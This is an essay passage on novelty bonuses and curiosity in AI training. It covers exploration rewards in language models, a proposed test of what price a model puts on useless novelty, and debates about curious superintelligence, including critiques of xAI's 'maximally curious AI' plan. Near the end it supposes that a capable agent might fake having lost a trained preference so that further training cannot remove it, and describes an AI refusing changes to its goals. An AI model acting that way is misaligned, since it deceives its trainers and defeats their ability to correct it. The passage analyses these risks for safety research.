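A language model trained on mathematics problems explores possible lines of reasoning rather than an environment. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this exploration comes mainly from choosing words partly at random. Some researchers also add a novelty bonus.

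Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting how often the model had reasoned in a similar way. This failed because their method put most answers into the same few categories. They turned instead to how improbable an answer was according to the model that wrote it:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | earlier text)

T is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the answer, and π(oₜ | earlier text) is the probability the model gave each one. B is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. As the first section defines these terms, B is a bonus for surprise, not for information gain.

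The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for correctness, ω sets the weight of the bonus, α scales it and κ limits its size. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1. A right answer then earns between 1 and 1.33, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67, so no wrong answer can earn more than a right one.

The bonus can still make a less reliable method worthwhile. Suppose a familiar method is right with probability q and earns no bonus, while an unfamiliar one is right with probability p and earns the full bonus. The unfamiliar method has the higher expected reward if

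2p − 1 + 1/3 > 2q − 1

which means that p can be almost 17 percentage points lower than q. While the bonus lasts, training can therefore teach the model to give up some accuracy for unfamiliar reasoning.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with an exploration bonus, which raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. Another version gave a bonus where 16 separate estimates of future reward disagreed, which raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6. The researchers did not report whether either version made the model explore more in other kinds of task.

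They came close to the harder removal test when they compared ways of reducing the bonus during training. Keeping its weight constant gave an average score of 48.2, no better than training without a bonus. The best score, 50.6, came from a strong bonus that they removed abruptly before training ended. But they measured accuracy, how varied the model's word choices were, and the probabilities it assigned to its right and wrong answers, which don't show whether a preference for novelty survived. They could have tested this by giving the model problems it already solved reliably and counting how often it tried an unfamiliar, less reliable method after the bonus was gone.

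Rewarding a model for unfamiliar reasoning may not make novelty-seeking a lasting goal. As training makes an unfamiliar line of reasoning more likely, that reasoning becomes less surprising and earns a smaller bonus. The model also has no record of which methods it used in earlier problems. It could learn to vary its reasoning without learning to seek novelty.

*Count Counts* (2025) uses a count-based bonus for reasoning, but limits it because a bonus given too freely would lead to "aimless exploration". In mathematics tasks without external tools, the method gives no bonus for Python code in the answer, since the code is irrelevant there. Otherwise, a model might earn the bonus by writing unusual programs that don't help solve the task, a small version of the noisy-TV problem.

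### A curious character

Character training rewards a model for writing like a particular kind of assistant. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a three-stage method and applies it to eleven personas on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Developers first write a constitution, which describes the character. They then train the model to prefer replies that fit the description, and finally train it on text in which it reflects on its own character.

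If the character description called for curiosity, a reply with an interested follow-up question might rank above a plain answer. The reward would depend on how well the reply fitted the character, not on whether the subject was new to the model or whether the model learned anything from the question.

Researchers often measure a model's curiosity by its questions. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) found that 17 to 28 per cent of the questions models asked in four sets of conversations were oriented towards curiosity. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) counts a reply as curious only if it asks for information, so a reply that begins "I'm intrigued" and then lists facts about Brazilian football does not count.

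Even when a model asks a real question, it may only be following instructions. *CuriousTogether* (2026) prompts one set of agents to be curious and ask exactly one question, and prompts a matched set not to ask any. The same model can therefore seem curious or incurious depending on a sentence in its prompt.

Anthropic has also measured which tasks its models prefer, and it published results for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's 2026 system card, a document describing its abilities and risks. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, the model tended to prefer difficult tasks, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between preference and difficulty. It was also the first of six models with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involved more agency, which the summary describes as complexity and autonomous exploration. Its favourites included ethical dilemmas,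 questions about AI introspection and inventing fictional worlds. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had a stronger preference for creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8.

These preferences concern difficulty, agency and subject matter, not novelty. A model that prefers hard tasks may choose a programming task that closely resembles thousands it has seen over an easy question about something completely new to it. The results also don't show how much task reward a model would give up to explore. The evidence on character training lacks the worthless-information test and any measurement of whether the model seeks novelty in an unfamiliar setting. There may be no separate novelty bonus to remove, but researchers could still train the model further on task reward and check whether its choices change.

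A curious tone is even weaker evidence that a model values novelty. In the two-arm example from the first section, a model can write that it would love to know what the unfamiliar arm does and still take the sure reward every time. Writing this loses no reward, so a model that places no value on novelty could write it too. Another model might describe the same choice without enthusiasm and still give up reward to pull the unfamiliar arm.

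The same applies to impressions of a model's personality. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Claude Opus 4.8 had become more focused on tasks "at the expense of whimsy and curiosity". The change users notice could be in how the model writes or in what it chooses to do. Asking the model can't settle the matter either. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's own output repeatedly included requests for researchers to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

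### Curiosity copied from people

A language model that gave up reward for useless novelty might not have learned to do so from a novelty bonus. Training on human text teaches a model to predict what people write, including their questions, digressions and accounts of things they did out of curiosity. People sometimes choose new options that are no better than familiar ones, and a model that imitated them would do the same. It would have a standing drive, but this would be little evidence of whether novelty bonuses produce such drives.

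Some models explore well in worlds they weren't trained on. When Ye and colleagues asked models to explore, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent of the checkpoints and GPT-4.1 found 49.3 per cent. Human text and the developers' later training may both have contributed to this ability. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B's behaviour was most varied before reinforcement learning. Ordinary training greatly reduced this variety, while meta-training preserved more of it. The variety therefore came from earlier training, although it wasn't necessarily directed at anything unfamiliar.

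However, a model can learn from human text and still explore differently from people. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan and Xie, 2025) compared people with older language models in *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most of the models did worse than people, with the exception of OpenAI's o1. The conventional models chose mainly by uncertainty, while people also considered empowerment, which is roughly how many further possibilities an element might open up.

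Another difficulty is that a model may have read about slot-machine tasks and know that exploring on the last pull is pointless. It could give the textbook answer in those tasks but behave differently in a setting it does not recognise as a test.

Researchers can separate these influences by training one copy of a model on task reward and another on the same tasks with a novelty bonus. Both copies have learned from the same human text, so any consistent difference in what they give up for novelty is much easier to attribute to the bonus.

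### Putting a price on a useless novelty

A suitable choice task could use drawers marked with invented symbols. Opening a drawer earns points and reveals a string of random letters. For nine rounds, the model must open the same drawer, which always reveals the same string. In the tenth round, it can open that drawer again for 10 points or open one it has never tried for 10 − c points. The prompt gives both amounts and states that the game ends after this round and that the strings have no use. It does not mention novelty or curiosity.

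The model knows exactly what each drawer pays, so optimism about an unfamiliar option can't explain its choice. The experimenters repeat the game with different symbols and positions, and vary c from −1 to 5. They then fit

P(new drawer) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − bc))

where a measures the attraction of the new drawer when both pay the same, and b measures how strongly the model responds to losing points. The price of novelty is a/b, the loss at which the model chooses each drawer half the time. If a is 1 and b is 2, the price is 0.5 points. The model opens the new drawer in 73 per cent of games when it loses nothing by doing so, but in only 5 per cent when it loses 2 points. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, use this kind of calculation to estimate what models would pay for features of a trip.

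The drawer task only works if the points matter to the model. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 still chose the least convenient option about 25 per cent of the time despite a large difference in coins. They may have strongly preferred the subject they found there, but the paper notes that it is unclear what the coins meant to them. The drawer task should therefore include games with two familiar drawers that give 10 and 8 points. If a model often chooses 8, it is making mistakes or points don't matter to it, and the number of points it gives up for novelty would be a poor measure of how much it values novelty.

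For a model with further training, the experimenters could replace points with something the model was rewarded for in training. For instance, a Minesweeper agent might lose one of its remaining moves if it opens the new drawer. The experimenters would also first have to check that the model recognises the final round, as in the first section.

The experimenters would give the task to three copies of one model. The first would be trained on task reward alone, the second on task reward plus a bonus, and the third like the second but then further on task reward alone. Suppose the copies would give up 0.1, 1.5 and 1.2 points, respectively, to open a new drawer. The bonus has then created a preference for useless novelty, and most of that preference has survived the harder test of further training without the bonus. If the third copy would also give up only 0.1 points, the preference has not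 lasted. Repeating the final choice with unfamiliar files or web links in place of drawers would show whether the model seeks novelty in general or has only learned to open new drawers.

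## Whether an advanced AI would keep, drop or replace its curiosity

The agents in the earlier experiments had no way to change their own preferences. A much more capable AI might understand how it came to like novelty and be able to change that preference, either in itself or in the systems it helps to train. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether it would. Most of their arguments concern systems that nobody has built, so experiments provide evidence about only some of their premises.

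### Doing the work of curiosity without the drive

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could seek out the information it needs without delighting in discovery. It could estimate the value of information and investigate whatever is worth the time and resources. The piece is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence. It responds to readers who expect any superintelligence to be curious. They reason that a mind with no interest in new things would miss facts it needs, so if it lacked curiosity, it would give itself some.

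The hard case is information whose use nobody can foresee. A person might dig at an odd patch of soil just to know what is there, and find buried treasure. According to the supplement, a mind could notice that such digging has sometimes turned up something valuable and adopt a policy based on that record. Suppose 1 in 500 odd patches has held something worth 1,000 minutes of work. A look is then worth 2 minutes on average, so the mind should look whenever it takes less time than that. If the record worsens to 1 in 5,000, the limit drops to 12 seconds. Human curiosity doesn't adjust like this. The mathematics of lightning often bores students, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

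A mind with such a policy would have no reason to add a liking for discovery. The supplement compares adding one to taking a drug that makes people delight in opening car doors. Drivers open the door to get into the car, and someone who enjoyed opening it for its own sake might never get in.

The same argument covers boredom. A superintelligence that wanted only to eat tasty cheesecake might use up one galaxy out of a billion trying every plausible kind, then make the best one over and over until the end of time. A person would find this dull, but the AI would have no reason to care. The example assumes that the best cheesecake stays the best. In a changing world, the AI would have to explore again from time to time, though still only as a means to tasty cheesecake.

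The calculation may be too difficult for some agents. The foraging birds benefited from a reward for unfamiliar actions only while they could not plan far enough ahead. This fits the supplement's view of a superintelligence, although results from a small grid are weak evidence about one. An agent can also follow a crude rule without valuing what the rule leads to. The policy about soil is such a rule, and the mind would drop it as soon as digging stopped being useful.

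The supplement treats pure calculation as the most likely outcome but not a certain one, and expresses more confidence that AI won't have human curiosity specifically. It also concedes that language models, like people, may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake. An AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop "its own set of instincts and desires" about information. This possibility applies to many of the agents described earlier, because their designers gave them a novelty bonus. If training has already given an AI a drive to explore, it matters little whether a mind without that drive would add it.

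### Would an agent that values novelty want to stop?

According to the supplement, even an AI that starts with a curiosity drive "might well choose to replace it" with a more efficient calculation. Because its resources are finite, the AI can get more of whatever else it wants by not spending them on useless puzzles.

But another of the supplement's examples suggests that this can't be true of every curious agent. In it, an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes considers remodeling itself to pursue happiness. The AI foresees that its later self would be glad of the change but would make fewer cubes. It refuses because it judges the change by what it wants now. An AI that wants new experiences for their own sake can reason the same way. Without that drive, it would skip anything new that wasn't useful, and its present self would see that as a loss.

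Appealing to efficiency doesn't show that an advanced AI would drop or replace its curiosity, because an agent is efficient only relative to its goals. If novelty is one of those goals, time spent on a novel puzzle isn't wasted, even if the puzzle serves no other goal. A footnote in the supplement more or less allows for this, since it limits the expected pressure towards efficiency to AIs that have no preference for pursuing information in an emotional way.

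Replacement is more plausible for an agent that is drawn to new things when it meets them but doesn't value future novelty when it plans. Suppose that each day it can either do a task worth 10 points or look at something new but useless, which attracts it as strongly as 12 points would. It looks every time. If it also values tomorrow's novelty at 12 points when it plans today, giving up the drive would lose it 2 points a day, so it keeps the drive. If it gives tomorrow's novelty no value, giving up the drive would gain it 10 points a day. People are in a similar position when they block a video site in the morning because they know they would otherwise watch it at night.

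Both versions of this agent give up reward for worthless novelty, so both have a standing drive. The worthless-information test therefore can't show which version would remove it. Experimenters would have to offer that choice in advance, for example by letting the agent give up some reward before a game to have the unfamiliar option taken away. An agent that did this, but still chose the unfamiliar option whenever it was available, would probably replace its drive if it could.

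An agent might also keep its curiosity but stop relying on it to learn. It could calculate the value of information when it needed to learn something and still seek novelty for its own sake, much as a person who knows how to eat well may still enjoy cake. Its curiosity would continue to use some of its resources.

### Curiosity in a population that shares what it learns

The essayist Gwern, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, doubts that most AIs would acquire the drive at all. On this view, curiosity is a learned ability like any other and emerges only where it increases reward. The world must be unfamiliar enough that the agent can't rely on what it already knows, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless. The agent must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough to gain more from the knowledge than it gave up to get it. Plants, for example, can do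 little with knowledge and are never curious. The experiments on learning to explore from task reward support the points about lifespan and memory, at least for instrumental exploration.

Animals need curiosity partly because each one starts life knowing so little. A kitten has to play at hunting because it can't inherit what an adult cat has learned. A robot cat could start with the weights of a fully trained robot cat. If that training had included many slightly different bodies, the new robot could adjust to its own body within seconds or minutes.

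A population that pools its experience needs even less curiosity from each member. Suppose a firm has 1,000 delivery robots and believes there is an 80 per cent chance that route A is faster than route B. It could send about 800 robots by A and 200 by B, with each robot acting as if its route were certainly faster. By evening the pooled results would give the shared model a good estimate of which route is faster, although no robot set out to learn anything. This is Thompson sampling spread over a fleet, and Gwern compares its members to "zealous closed-minded fanatics". Records of human behaviour can also reduce the need for curiosity, since a robot that has learned from videos of people's reckless stunts may not need to try them.

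The fleet as a whole still explores, because the program that assigns robots to routes uses both routes. Someone who tested only one robot would miss this, and a similar problem arises with the reward networks that learned when to encourage exploration.

Pooling experience across a fleet of AIs helps with situations that recur. It helps less when a problem arises only once, such as finding out why a particular experiment failed, because the other AIs may have seen nothing relevant. The AI working on that problem would have to explore by itself, though it could choose what to explore by calculation rather than out of curiosity.

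A bigger gap in the argument is that it covers how curiosity begins but barely covers how it ends. A drive that emerged because it increased reward might persist after it stopped doing so, as the pursuit of keys did. Gwern could answer that a fleet with continually updated shared weights is always being trained on task reward, which should gradually reduce wasteful exploration. An AI with frozen weights would not have this ongoing training to correct it.

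### A reward for the beginning of training

Some alignment researchers think designers will have to reward curiosity, but only for a while. They have in mind future AI built somewhat like a brain, with one part that learns from scratch and another that steers it with rewards. A learner that knows nothing can't reason that information will be useful, so something has to reward it for investigating. Later, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell can seek out surprises because it has learned from experience that they lead to better cells. People also seek information because it is useful. Someone with a broken boiler may read the whole manual even though almost anything else would interest them more.

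Even at the start, curiosity alone might not be enough to interest an AI in people. Some very simple computer programs generate intricate patterns forever, and a curious learner might study only those. These researchers therefore suggest that designers would also need to reward attention to human language and activity.

One concern is that curiosity becomes dangerous once an AI is capable, because it competes with what people want. An AI that could rescue someone from a burning house might hesitate because it was curious about how people behave when they are on fire. An AI that only wanted to save the person would still consider every way of getting them out, because that would help save them.

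Critics worry that an AI without curiosity would fail to notice changes, such as a fire hose that is now within reach. The usual answer compares curiosity to protecting the queen in chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, had no separate reward for keeping its queen. It learned when the queen matters by winning and losing games, and it can sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. Similarly, an AI capable enough to see that it was missing important changes could start checking for them.

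Designers might also avoid the early reward for novelty by starting with a language model, which already knows a lot about the world, and training it to act. The argument that a beginner needs curiosity would then hardly apply.

### Does switching off the reward switch off the preference?

Designers can switch off a reward, but by then the agent may already value the things that earned it. None of the experiments described earlier shows how much of that preference would remain after further training.

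A capable agent, unlike the smaller ones, might pretend during further training that it had already lost interest in novelty, which would leave the training little to correct. By the reasoning of the titanium-cube example, an agent that values novelty for its own sake has a reason to protect that value if it understands that its designers are about to remove it. An agent that explores only as a means to other goals has no such reason, since ending the reward for novelty would not deprive it of anything it wants.

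The designers would therefore want to stop the novelty bonus after the agent has learned that information is useful but before it understands its own training. Both kinds of understanding probably develop together, so there may be no good time to stop it. Researchers could look for one by training several copies of an agent and stopping the bonus at a different point in each. They would then give every copy the same amount of further training on task reward. If the copies that kept the bonus longer would give up more reward to see something new but useless, waiting makes the preference harder to remove.

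### Does human-level learning require the drive?

Others go further and argue that no AI could learn as people do without such a drive. They point out that many video games give points every few seconds, but everyday life rarely rewards anyone, so a learner needs to generate its own rewards. Knowledge is useful for almost any long-term goal, and so is empowerment, which here means being in a position to bring about many different things. A reward for either would help an agent whatever it later wanted. They think this also explains why children play and why people so quickly learn the value of money. They don't think the drive makes an AI safe, and would combine it with something like empathy.

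The argument supports a curiosity drive early in learning more than a permanent one. If knowledge helps with almost any goal, a capable agent can work this out and seek knowledge as a means to its goals.

Language models are also evidence against the argument, which starts from a shortage of rewards. A model that learns to predict text gets a correction at every word, so it doesn't have that shortage. Gwern points out that models such as GPT-4 do very well with no drives built into their design, while attempts to build drives in, such as Agent57, a game-playing successor to *Never Give Up*, seem to lead to no further progress. Dai and colleagues did improve a language model's mathematics by giving it an exploration bonus, but only slightly.

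Defenders of the view could reply that the text records what curious people found out. The model would then have the results of curiosity without being curious itself, and it might need its own curiosity to discover anything new. However, agents can also learn to explore from task reward alone if they receive it often enough, and nobody knows whether research beyond what people already know would provide reward that often.

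### Making an AI safe by making it curious

Elon Musk has proposed relying on curiosity to keep AI safe. When he launched xAI, he said the company would build an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to learn the tasks that people can, with the purpose of "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because people are interesting, and added that "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars". He also wanted to avoid programming morality into an AI, because that raises the question of whose morality to use and because he feared that an AI taught to be good could become the opposite.

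Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) argues that an AI's interest in people would not necessarily protect them. Many scientists are interested in fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted about flourishing societies and turn to other subjects, or study simulated people instead because they take fewer resources.

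The danger depends on what kind of curiosity the AI has. If it seeks information gain, it will lose interest in people as it comes to understand them. If it seeks novelty, it may prefer to create something else once people become familiar, such as the sentient lizard-people Alexander suggests. If it seeks surprise, it may prefer random noise. For example, if a predictor gives each letter of someone's writing a probability of one half, each letter scores 0.69 on the measure of surprise used earlier for language models, while each letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 scores 3.26.

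The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put similar objections to Musk in February 2026. Patel said that people are trying to understand the universe but have not spread chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that people could have exterminated the chimpanzees but had instead set aside protected areas for them. When Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than humans, Musk said that eliminating humanity would yield very few extra robots, and that the AI would never see how humanity might have developed.

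Musk has a point, because that information would be lost for good and a superintelligence might need few of its resources to keep people alive. But this is only a reason to keep some people, and it doesn't settle how well they would live or who would decide. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that being more interesting than rocks is not enough, because a maximally curious AI would compare people with the most interesting thing it could make from the same resources, and it could make its robots different from one another. Even if something like humans ranked first, the outcome "would likely be horrible", according to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

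Alexander's other objection is that nobody can reliably give an AI this goal. Suppose trainers reward every action that looks curious, and the AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is, a goal that earns the same reward in training as the intended one. An empty solar system is the easiest to know completely, so the AI might destroy this one once it was powerful enough.

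Alexander acknowledges that every AI company faces this problem, but he thinks the plan makes it harder to solve. Developers who want AIs to follow orders can practise on today's models, because obedient models are useful for office work. They could also tell an obedient AI to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, while an AI that wanted only to satisfy its curiosity would ignore the order to stop. And if training a goal into an AI risked producing the opposite goal, training for curiosity might produce an AI that preferred moon dust to cities. Musk told Patel that his claims were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying.

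Relying on a superintelligence's curiosity to protect people also depends on that curiosity lasting. If the superintelligence replaced it with a calculation of what was worth learning, people would lose whatever protection its interest in them had provided.

### What Musk and xAI say now

Musk merged xAI with SpaceX early in 2026, according to KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It*. He still argues that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI", a line that The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes from a widely shared video. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* reports a post on X in which he described the goals of Grok, xAI's language model, as being "eternally curious to know the deeper truth" and appreciating beauty.

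Musk told Patel that people would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, though they could try to give it the right values. By August 2026 he had repeated the prediction to staff at Cursor, a coding company he had bought. Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* reports that he concluded the merged company, SpaceXAI, should build technology to exercise that control automatically before its rivals do.

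xAI's *Our Mission*, a page whose timeline ends in December 2024, does not mention curiosity. It describes building AI "to accelerate human scientific discovery" and to advance "our collective understanding of the universe". This could be a safer goal. Mowshowitz notes that if people are the ones who must understand the universe, the goal requires people, but if any mind will do, it doesn't. An AI of the second kind could most easily answer the question of where humanity will go by making sure that it goes nowhere.

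None of these statements explains how training would make a model curious. When Patel asked how xAI would stop its models from cheating to earn reward, Musk talked about tools for tracing a mistake back through the network. He also said that future training would test a model's designs against the laws of physics, a test the model could not cheat. But a reward for designing rockets that fly is a task reward. It could teach the model to seek information that improves rockets without giving it any reason to be curious about people.

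### Disagreements about fact and about the word

Some of this dispute is about what "curiosity" means. Nearly everyone here expects an advanced AI to be curious in the sense of investigating unfamiliar things, the main exception being the single-minded members of Gwern's fleet. Hardly anyone thinks an AI must have the human emotion. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* mostly argues against the emotion, while those who want a curiosity reward for early training mean a term in the reward function. Gwern remarks that an agent could look curious to a naive observer without valuing information for its own sake. Those who think human-level learning requires curiosity often equate it with empowerment, so evidence that agents need to keep their options open can be mistaken for evidence that they need novelty.

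Other disagreements would remain even if everyone meant the same thing by "curiosity". Training runs could show how far a learner can get without a novelty reward, whether a preference for novelty survives after the reward stops, and how often an AI rewarded for looking curious learns some other goal instead. It is harder to find out whether a superintelligence would keep finding people interesting, and that question has no definite answer until someone says whether "interesting" means new, surprising or informative.
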